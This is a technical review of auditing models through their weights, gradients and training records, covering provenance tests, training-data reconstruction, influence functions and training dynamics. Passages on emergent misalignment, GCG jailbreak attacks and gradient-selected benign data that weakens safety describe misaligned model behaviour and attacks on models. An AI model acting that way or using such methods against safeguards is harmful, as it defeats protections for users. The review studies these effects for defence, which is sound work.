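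The test is most useful for checking a developer's account of where a model came from. Zhu and colleagues used it to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Llama 2 70B. The p-value was too small for the computer to represent, while two other models of the same size gave 0.54 and 0.57. The researchers also worked out which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had been used to initialise the smaller Llama 3.2 models, consistent with Meta's statement that it made them by pruning the 8B model. A tiny p-value is strong evidence against a claim that a model was trained from scratch, but a large one doesn't prove the claim, because the developer could have disguised the weights.

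### Recovering images from a classifier

Weights can also contain enough information to reconstruct individual training examples. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this with small image classifiers that choose between two classes. Many different weights can classify the training images correctly, but theory predicts which of them gradient descent will approach in certain simple networks. Apart from their overall scale, they satisfy the optimality conditions, called the KKT conditions, for finding the smallest weights that classify every training image with at least a fixed margin. One of these conditions is

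θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is all the weights, xᵢ is a training image, and yᵢ is its class, 1 or −1. Φ is the network's output, ∇Φ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and λᵢ is a nonnegative number. Only images exactly on the margin, the ones the network classifies least confidently, can have a λᵢ above zero.

The equation is easiest to understand for a network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient is the input itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of the training examples. After training on the single example (2, 0) with class 1, the weights are 0.25 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0). But the example (1, 0) multiplied by 0.5 gives the same weights, so the equation alone doesn't determine the training example.

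A larger network gives one equation for every weight. One classifier for small colour photographs had about 4.1 million weights, while its 500 training images contained 1.5 million pixel values. To find the images, Haim and colleagues start with 1,000 images of random noise and adjust the pixels and the λ values until the right-hand side of the equation is as close as possible to the real weights. Having more equations than unknowns suggests that this could work, though they acknowledge that a unique solution isn't guaranteed.

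Researchers recovered dozens of recognisable but slightly noisy training images from each of two classifiers, one trained to separate animals from vehicles and the other odd from even digits. However, they picked out the successes by comparing the results with the real training images, which an attacker wouldn't have. They ran the search 100 times per classifier, so an attacker would have to find the recovered images among 100,000 candidates, many of them noise.

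As the theory predicts, only images on or near the margin came out well, and reconstruction got harder as the training set grew. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such attacks were still limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple networks. They are far from being able to recover a language model's training data.

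### Finding text that trains a similar model

Haim and colleagues' search changes each pixel by tiny amounts, which doesn't work for text because there is nothing halfway between two words. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead search existing text for passages that would change the base model the way the unknown fine-tuning data did.

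The SELECT method needs both the base and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned model first labels every candidate passage. SELECT then calculates the gradient of the base model's loss on each passage, which gives the direction that training on it would move the weights. To save computation, SELECT uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses them. It then builds up a set of passages that together would move the base model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned model.

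Choosing the passages that individually fit best can give a poor set. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights by (1, 1), and training on passages A, B and C would move them by (3, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 2). A and B each have a higher cosine similarity to the fine-tuning change than C does, but together they give (6, 2), which moves the first weight three times as far as the second. A and C together give (3, 3), which has the same direction as the fine-tuning change. In the tests, choosing passages individually usually did worse than choosing them at random.

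For the main classification tests, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, then used SELECT to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages from 10,000 and trained a new model on them. The table gives the new model's accuracy, along with the results for random passages and the real data.

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
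| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT beat random selection every time, but came close to the real data only on news. Morris and colleagues also tested SELECT on Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned to predict ordinary documents. They scored the results by perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. On the three-billion-parameter model, SELECT reached 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random passages and 2.01 for the real data. On the one-billion-parameter model, it reached 2.61, but choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, so the weight difference added almost nothing.

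These experiments found substitutes for the training data but didn't recover the data itself. On the news task, the measured distance in meaning from the real texts was 1.07 for SELECT's passages and 1.11 for random ones. Replacing all the selected passages with real training examples would have lowered it to about 0.69. For the Llama models, SELECT's passages were hardly any closer to the real texts than random ones.

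Substitutes could help an auditor guess what kind of data a developer used, but they can't prove that the developer used a particular article, because a model can learn similar things from different texts.

Morris and colleagues also mixed the real fine-tuning data into the candidate pool. Results improved as its share rose from about 10% to 90%, which they take as a sign that an adversary might be able to locate the real data. That is possible, but random selection would also pick more real examples as their share rose, so the improvement alone doesn't show that SELECT can identify them.

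### The privacy cost of checking training data

An auditor who suspects that a developer trained on a particular document could check for it without reconstructing it. *ImpMIA* turns Haim and colleagues' equation into a membership test, which takes a pool of candidate examples and looks for those that best fit the weights as training data. A reliable version for language models could help show that a developer had trained on pirated books or benchmark questions.

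The same test could reveal private information. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis. Reconstruction would be worse because the attacker wouldn't already need to have the record. Haim and colleagues give the example of recovering patients' records from a model inside a medical device.

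The developer of a closed model could let an auditor run these tests confidentially. Once the weights are public, anyone can download them and run any attack, including ones invented years later. Morris and colleagues advise developers to be cautious about releasing weights for this reason, although the leakage they found was much less than exact recovery.

Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained model, usually by adding noise during training. But the method protects every example equally, so the noise that hides a patient's record would also make it harder for an auditor to show that the developer had trained on a particular copyrighted article.

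## Tracing behaviour and uncertainty with gradients and curvature

A model's developer, unlike most outsiders, has its training data and can try to find out which examples caused a particular behaviour. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results. Testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s, use the gradients and loss curvature of a single trained model to estimate how removing an example would change the results.

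### Removing a number from an average

Training ideally ends where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Suppose a training example z now gets a little extra weight, ε, and the best weights shift by Δθ. Moving the weights changes the gradient of the old loss by about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The extra weight on z adds ε∇L(z). At the new best point these two terms must cancel, so

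Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight θ is fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(z − θ)² for each number z. The best θ is their mean, 3. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 3, and the gradient of the loss for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change θ by −3/3 = −1. The true change is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

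The prediction has the right direction but is too small, because removing the 6 lowers the curvature from 3 to 2 and the formula still uses 3. With 1,000 numbers instead of three, this error would be only 0.1%. The formula is therefore most accurate for small changes to a large dataset.

To get from weights to behaviour, you multiply by the gradient of whatever you want to explain. If φ is the model's loss on a harmful reply, then

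Δφ = −ε∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

If removing z would raise this loss, then z was making the harmful reply more likely.

### Approximations for large models

A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store. The Hessian also usually has no inverse, as Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. In some directions the weights can change without affecting the loss, for example when the weights in one ReLU layer double and those in the next halve. The curvature in these directions is zero, and the formula would divide by it. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, but the results then depend partly on the constant.

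TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, avoids the Hessian. A training step on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, and that changes the loss on a query q by roughly −η∇L(q)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(q; θₜ)·∇L(z; θₜ)

If the gradients for z and q are (1, 1) and (2, 1), their dot product is 3, so training on z helps with q. If they are (1, −3) and (2, 1), the dot product is −1, so training on z makes the model worse on q. The method requires checkpoints from training and doesn't account for later steps undoing an earlier one.

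Comparing gradients still takes a lot of computation when each one contains a number for every weight in the model. TRAK, from Park and colleagues (2023), multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It also averages over several trained models or checkpoints to reduce noise.

EK-FAC keeps the curvature but assumes it has a simple structure. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a 4,096×4,096 layer, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to calculate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. However, more data doesn't remove the errors caused by the assumed structure, and Kreer and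 colleagues note that EK-FAC leaves out some parts of a model, such as its normalisation layers.

### Agreement with actual retraining

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training data, and record its loss on a test example. The LDS is the rank correlation between these losses and the losses the method predicted.

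*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) obtained by far the highest scores. Its method calculates the derivative exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. It starts with the final measurement and uses the chain rule to find how each training step contributed to it and how the weight on each example affected that step. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the underlying algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the rest. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced this algorithm and applied it to models with up to two billion parameters.

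When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of a small image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For adapters trained on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, it scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true ones in absolute terms, whereas the researchers had to rescale the other methods' predictions to fit them on the same graph. MAGIC became less accurate when more of the data was removed, with noticeably lower scores at 20%.

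The comparison is somewhat harsh on the older methods. Ilyas and Engstrom wanted to know how one specific model would have turned out, so they fixed the starting weights and the order of the data and varied only which examples were included. TRAK and EK-FAC predict the average behaviour of newly trained models, which can differ by chance even when trained on identical data. But an investigation into why a particular model misbehaved needs predictions about that model.

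MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one test example on the small image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their computation hardly increases with more test examples, whereas MAGIC's increases in proportion. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the derivatives for many test examples at once.

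MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard ones don't. A few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can fix this, but MAGIC can't then attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Only someone who can replay the training run can use MAGIC, which rules out nearly every outside auditor.

### Influence from randomly moved weights

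Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian in another way. They repeatedly move the weights by small random amounts, favouring positions where the training loss stays low, and record the loss on every example each time. If the losses on z and q tend to rise and fall together, then training more on z should lower the loss on q. The Bayesian influence of z on any quantity φ is

−Cov(L(z), φ)

where Cov is the covariance over the random positions.

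This gives the same answer as the classical formula for the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The random positions of θ have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1/3. The covariance between ½(6 − θ)² and θ is −3 × 1/3 = −1, so a small extra weight ε on the 6 should raise θ by ε, as before. In a neural network, the covariance can also reflect complexities in the shape of the loss that a Hessian doesn't capture, and a flat direction doesn't cause division by zero.

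On small image classifiers, the Bayesian method's LDS matched EK-FAC's to within the margin of error, and both did better than TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times faster there, but about 100 times slower on the largest Pythia models. The speed test used only 400 training passages and 18 queries, which favours the Bayesian method because EK-FAC needs a lot of computation however few there are. Kreer and colleagues didn't retrain those large models to check the method's accuracy where it was fastest relative to EK-FAC. They ran that check on only one language model, a Pythia with 14 million parameters, and EK-FAC scored better, probably because it is difficult to sample good positions for the weights.

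### Are influence functions too fragile to trust?

Basu, Pope and Feizi raised the best-known objection in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021). They compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the test example and on whether training had penalised large weights. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best point, but a deep network has many equally good ones.

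Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 with *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They agreed that the estimates match retraining poorly, but found that they predict the result of a different procedure quite accurately. This procedure starts from the finished weights and adjusts them to fit z less well, while keeping the weights and the predictions on all the other data close to what they were. This gives the estimates a valid interpretation, but it weakens the claim an auditor can make, because they don't show what the model would have been like if it had never seen z.

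MAGIC provides stronger counterevidence. It shows that an exact derivative predicts the results of retraining almost perfectly when little of the training data changes. The first-order approach therefore works in deep networks, and much of the earlier failure came from poor approximations of the derivative. This applies only to training that is smooth and repeatable.

A rough ranking of the data is also enough for many purposes. Predicting how removing a random 1% of the data will affect one test example requires detecting a tiny change. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest scores and measuring average behaviour is a much easier test, because errors on individual examples partly cancel out. EK-FAC can do badly on the first task and still be useful for the second.

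### Which bad advice causes misalignment

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of removal test to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then asked it 44 general questions ten times each. Another language model judged 45% of the answers to be misaligned.

To find the training examples responsible, the researchers first needed a gradient that represented misalignment. They calculated the gradient for each answer and weighted it by how misaligned that answer was compared with others to the same question, so features that all the answers shared, such as being in English, cancelled out. They then ranked the training examples by influence, removed some of them, and retrained the model 12 times with different random seeds.

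Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to nearly 55%. The ranking was also informative between these extremes, because when the researchers divided the ranked data into ten equal groups and trained on one group at a time, more influential groups generally produced more misaligned models.

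A drop from 45% to 40% does little to repair a model, and a developer who knew that all the data was bad would discard it. The more worrying result is that training on only 5% of the examples produced misalignment rates from 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose.

They also tried to get the same effect with filters based only on the text. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful content, labelled every example unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence in that label. Removing the 20% ranked most harmful had no significant effect, and removing the least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. Using a language model to score each example for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential harm also worked less well than EK-FAC. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation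 for their influence.

WildGuard did much better in a more realistic test, where half of the training examples were good advice. It separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC, and filtering with it could change the misalignment rate as much as filtering with EK-FAC. If bad data is recognisable from the text, a classifier can find it with less computation.

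Models trained on the least influential 20% also gave bad career advice less often, with the rate falling from about 95% to just under 80%. Some of the influence scores' success therefore comes from identifying examples that teach the narrow task well, rather than examples that make bad behaviour spread beyond it. Simple cosine similarity between gradients did almost as well as EK-FAC, so the curvature, which is the hard part to calculate, added little.

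### Does one model's ranking work for another?

Paulo and colleagues compared rankings across the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. For automotive advice, the correlations between most models were 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice, some were negative. Rankings from the same model trained with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was in the intended direction but generally smaller. A developer therefore can't assume that a list of dangerous examples published for one model will be right for another.

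### Searching for a concept instead of a reply

An influence function usually starts from a particular reply, but much of what makes a reply likely is unrelated to why it is harmful. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuned model that recommended buying a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced the reply to training data about legal terms and tax relief.

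Their alternative, Concept Influence, uses a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil", and finds the training examples that strengthen the model's activation along that direction. For the weapon reply, it found data about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and filtered the data by score. Concept Influence gave better results than ordinary influence functions for both evil and sycophancy on every dataset.

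They also tested a much simpler filter, which only runs the original model on each example and measures how far its activations point along the direction for evil. The filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. The filter worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed completely on a dataset of incorrect mathematics solutions, where the link to evil is far from obvious.

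Kowal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Akyürek and colleagues in which BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, sometimes did better than influence-based methods at finding the training text behind a fact. Word matching suits facts because a passage about a fact usually contains the same names. Gradients are more useful for linking bad career advice to a wish to rule the world, because the two have few words in common.

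### Filtering ordinary training data

Developers mostly train on ordinary data, where harmful examples are rare or hard to recognise. Influence functions have already improved reliability with such data. Orgad and colleagues mention their use for finding mislabelled examples. They also mention a 2025 robot-learning project that used influence functions to discard harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data.

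The results for safety are more mixed. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports that standard influence functions are ineffective against toxic language. Removing up to 10% of the training data for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and retraining the model from scratch reduced toxicity by at most 10%. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) found that attribution worked for short outputs, such as gender-biased ones, but often failed for long harmful replies, which depend on a mixture of safe and unsafe data. For long replies, the paper's method first uses a moderation classifier.

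Kowal and colleagues tested their filters on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. Training a Qwen model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The simple activation filter did best. Training on only the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The evil score was low even without filtering, but the result counts against using influence functions here, since the activation filter did better and was 20 times faster.

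Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) make the best case for gradients in *Follow the Gradient*. They filtered Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples, by comparing each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe replies. They left out the curvature, used only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model, and stored just 64 numbers per example for each layer. These shortcuts let them process the whole dataset in about an hour on eight processors.

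They then removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe replies and trained three other models on the rest. They attacked these models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. For comparison, they had a language-model judge choose which 20% to remove instead, based on which examples' content it considered least safe. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

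| Model | All data | Judge's filter | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The gradient filter also gave the lowest success rate for a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful request over several messages. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The "up to 22%" reduction that Reddy and colleagues report is relative, and at least 30% of the GCG attacks still succeeded.

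The judge was unlikely to do well in this test, because the examples that weaken safety don't look harmful. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by He and colleagues in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. A comparison with Kowal and colleagues' activation filter would have been more informative, because that filter also picks up more than the surface of the text. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the improvement required gradients.

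Reddy and colleagues used the same small Qwen model to select the data for all three models. This does not necessarily contradict Paulo and colleagues' finding that rankings transfer poorly, because the tasks were different. Reddy and colleagues looked for examples that weaken safety in a large and varied dataset, while Paulo and colleagues ranked examples that were all bad advice and so differed much less from one another.

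Reddy and colleagues also checked whether gradients connect insecure code to the broader harmful replies it causes. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 similar examples of secure code. In a misaligned Mistral model, the insecure examples had gradients more like those of the harmful replies, with an AUC of 0.865. In a Qwen model the AUC was only 0.604, too low to pick out individual examples reliably.

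Attribution can at least lead to new hypotheses. The filter removed a disproportionate number of examples containing Python error messages, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers might teach a model to comply immediately, but they say they haven't shown this. Removing only one of these types and retraining would be an easy way to test it.

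### Turning curvature into uncertainty

The Hessian is useful even without a question about particular examples, because it measures how firmly the data determines each weight. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, few other values would fit the data. If it hardly rises, many would. The Laplace approximation expresses this by replacing the single set of trained weights θ* with a bell curve around it:

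θ ~ N(θ*, H⁻¹)

Here the loss must be a negative log-probability, and H includes any penalty on large weights. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with an assumed noise variance of 1, the curve has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1/3, so the fitted mean is uncertain by about 0.58 in either direction. The random positions in the Bayesian influence calculation had the same mean and variance.

For a new input, the variance of the output is approximately gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 100 and 1. If an output depends only on the first weight, with a gradient of (1, 0), its variance is 0.01. If it depends only on the second, with a gradient of (0, 1), its variance is 1. The model should be much less confident in the second case, because the output relies on a weight that the training data barely determined.

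A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make language models overconfident. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to adapters after ordinary fine-tuning. They needed the curvature only for the adapter's weights, and approximated it with the same kind of structure as EK-FAC. The method considerably improved the calibration of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B.

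The method treats the base model's weights as certain, so it can't measure uncertainty about anything the model learned in pretraining. It also describes only the region around one solution, although a very different set of weights might fit the data just as well. Curvature measures how strongly the data supports the weights, not whether the data is true. A model trained on thousands of consistent but false statements would have high curvature and give wrong answers with high confidence.

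### Separating memorised text from general skills

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used curvature to find where a model stores memorised text. Weights used to recite a particular passage matter a great deal for that passage and hardly at all for anything else, while weights used for a general skill matter somewhat for many inputs.

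Averaging curvature over the training data separates directions in the weights that affect many examples from those that affect a single memorised passage. For example, across 1,000 training examples, one direction might have a curvature of 1 on every example, which averages to 1. Another might have a curvature of 100 on one memorised passage and zero on the rest, which averages to only 0.1, so it can look flat overall even though it is very sharp for that passage.

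Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature in language models and vision transformers, split the weight matrices into components, and deleted the flattest ones. The edited language models recited far less memorised text. A developer can make this edit without a list of the memorised passages. Compared with BalancedSubnet, a recent unlearning method, it was better at suppressing passages that nobody had specifically targeted and did less damage to the models' general ability to predict text.

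However, the edit consistently harmed arithmetic and factual recall. The models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the facts, and their logical reasoning was largely unaffected. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall also depend on specialised directions that few inputs use, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum or fact.

That limits the method's usefulness for privacy. A country's capital and a private person's phone number may both be stored in directions that look flat on average, and curvature alone doesn't show which one a developer would want to delete.

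## Signals recorded while a model is being trained

Records from training can show things that the final weights don't, such as which examples a model kept getting wrong, when an ability appeared, and when the model started to exploit a flaw in its reward. Only someone who saved these records can use them, which usually means the developer.

If signals recorded during training appear early enough, the developer can act on them by stopping the run or changing the data. Researchers found many of these signals by studying runs whose outcome they already knew, and only a few have predicted anything in advance.

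### Examples that a model learns and forgets

In 2018, Toneva and colleagues counted "forgetting events", in which an image classifier gets a training example wrong after classifying it correctly earlier in training. The models never forgot roughly 31% of the images in CIFAR-10 once they had learned them, and training without most of these images barely affected accuracy. Images that the researchers had given random labels were forgotten unusually often. A dog labelled "truck" conflicts with what the model learns from other dogs, so later training steps tend to undo what it learned from that label.

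*Dataset Cartography*, by Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), applied a similar idea to language tasks. The method records the probability that the model gives to each example's label after every pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. An example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 has a confidence of 0.15 and a variability of 0.05, so the model never learned it. One with 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.30, so the model kept changing its answer. Many examples of the first kind were mislabelled. Training on the second kind helped models most with unfamiliar data.

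The final model often can't show which labels are wrong, because a large network eventually fits the wrong labels too. But an unusual example with a correct label can have the same training history as a mislabelled one. These records are therefore a good way to choose which labels a person should check, but using them to filter data automatically is risky because it could remove the rare cases that a model most needs for training.

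### Declining to answer where checkpoints disagreed

Both methods need to know each example's label, so they don't work on new inputs. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, got around this by comparing a model's checkpoints with its own final answer. If the late checkpoints gave different answers, the model declines to answer. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the current version of the score for an input x:

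g(x) = Σ (t/T)ᵏ aₜ

Here T is the number of checkpoints, and aₜ is 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the final model and 0 if it agrees. The model answers only if g is below a chosen threshold. The exponent k makes late disagreements count for more, and values from 1 to 3 worked best.

Suppose a model has four checkpoints, k is 1, and the final answer is "cat". An input on which the checkpoints answered dog, cat, cat, cat scores 0.25, while one on which they answered cat, cat, dog, cat scores 0.75, because a disagreement at the third checkpoint counts three times as much as one at the first. For a model that predicts numbers, aₜ is the distance between the checkpoint's prediction and the final one.

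In the 2022 tests on photographs of house numbers, a network that used an earlier version of the score to choose which images to answer could answer 88.1% of them while getting 0.5% of its answers wrong. When it used the final model's own confidence instead, it could answer only 70.0% at the same error rate.

The thesis also compares the method with an ensemble of ten separately trained models, a standard way to measure uncertainty. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 image classifiers when each method rejects the 20% of images it scores as least reliable.

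| Dataset | No rejection | Final model's confidence | Checkpoints | Ensemble | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Food101 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| StanfordCars | 77.6 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 89.7 |

The checkpoints did about as well as the ensemble, which takes ten times as much training. Ten checkpoints were enough when the model rejected no more than 30% to 50% of inputs, so the two methods also take about the same computation to run. An ensemble is normally more accurate than a single model even before rejecting any inputs, but the comparison leaves out this advantage because Rabanser matched every method's accuracy before rejection. There is also a lot of room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, a perfect method would reject only wrong answers and reach 93.9% accuracy.

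Under differential privacy, using checkpoints from a single run also avoids the extra noise that an ensemble of separately trained models needs. Training ten models on the same private data reveals more about it than training one, so the ensemble needs more noise for the same protection. The privacy guarantee for a single run already covers its checkpoints.

The main weakness is that all the checkpoints come from one run. Separately trained models can settle on very different solutions, while late checkpoints mostly sample the region around one of them. If the model settled early on a wrong answer, the checkpoints will all give that answer, and so will the model. The experiments covered only image classification, regression and forecasting with fairly small networks. Running even ten checkpoints of a large language model for every reply would take a lot of compute.

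### Recording every update

Checkpoints don't record what happens between them. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an attempt to keep a complete record in early experiments on small language models. The researchers trained a three-layer model with 12.2 million weights on Wikipedia text and saved the change each training example made to each weight, except in the embeddings. They had to separate the examples because the totals for a batch of 20 were too noisy to interpret.

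The researchers then took the largest changes to each neuron's weights and looked for words that were unusually common in the training examples that caused them. One neuron's weights changed sharply after examples containing "war". Switching that neuron off changed the model's top prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either beforehand or afterwards. The researchers couldn't identify this neuron from its activations.

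The method worked much worse in the first layer. Switching off one neuron there changed the predictions of 330 words, only eight of which the training record had pointed to. Even the "war" neuron affected many other words, so the record was a useful but incomplete guide to its function.

The researchers argue that such records could expose defects that no efficient method can find in the final weights, because the record would show the defect forming. They didn't plant a backdoor to test this. They also call the storage comparatively cheap, which is doubtful for large models. Their record took up 882 gigabytes even though it left out the embeddings, which hold most of the model's weights. Recording a billion weights over the same small dataset would take roughly a million gigabytes.

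### When induction heads form

Some changes during training are large enough to show up in the whole model's behaviour. The standard example is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. These attention heads continue repeated sequences. After "A B C A B", an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier B, which makes C more likely. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so the induction head can find the token marked "B".

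Olsson and colleagues tracked this ability during training by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference is small, because the model makes little use of distant context. In the models they studied, the difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as the induction heads formed. The ordinary loss curve had a small bump at the same time.

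Deleting the heads from a finished model shows that the model uses them, but not that their formation caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each token automatically carried information about the previous one. A one-layer model, which normally can't form this circuit, learned to use distant context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. These results are much stronger evidence that the circuit caused the improvement than the fact that both appeared at the same time.

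However, a score can jump even when the model itself changes gradually. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 80% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer jumps from 11% to 60%. Some reported jumps in ability disappear under a smoother measure, though Barez and colleagues cite others that remain. Gradual changes in a model's parts can also have a sudden combined effect. In one controlled setting, many heads slowly became more like induction heads, and together they produced a sharp improvement.

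Some structures do not survive until the end of training. For example, some induction heads later take on a different role in learning from examples in a prompt. Someone with only the final weights could see what those heads do now but could not tell what they did before.

### The local learning coefficient

To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues needed a test for one particular ability. Researchers use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to try to detect changes in a model's structure without knowing in advance what to look for. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Roughly, a low LLC means that the weights can move in many directions with almost no effect on the loss.

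The exact definition uses the volume V(ε) of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. For a single weight w with loss w², the weights within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. For the loss w⁴, the range is wider and λ is ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss at all adds nothing to λ. The Hessian can't tell the last two cases apart, because the curvature of w⁴ is also zero at its minimum.

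Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by moving the trained weights w* at random, as Kreer and colleagues did to calculate influence, and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

λ ≈ nβ(average L(w) − L(w*))

Here n is the number of training examples, and β controls how far the weights move. In the two examples, this gives the expected values of ½ and ¼.

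Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) of small transformers during training and found that it changed when known structures formed. A later version of the method estimates the LLC of one attention head at a time. In a two-layer transformer, heads with similar roles had similar curves over training. Researchers used these curves to find a previously unknown circuit for common groups of words, which can have other words between them. They did not have to write a test for such groups first, which is the main attraction of the method.

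Susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure how part of a network responds to a small shift in the data, for example towards computer code. They are calculated from correlations between losses as the weights move at random. In a transformer with three million weights, the pattern of responses separated induction heads from heads that predict common word groups. A follow-up study applied the method to training checkpoints, tracked the induction circuit as it formed, and found a structure that counts spaces.

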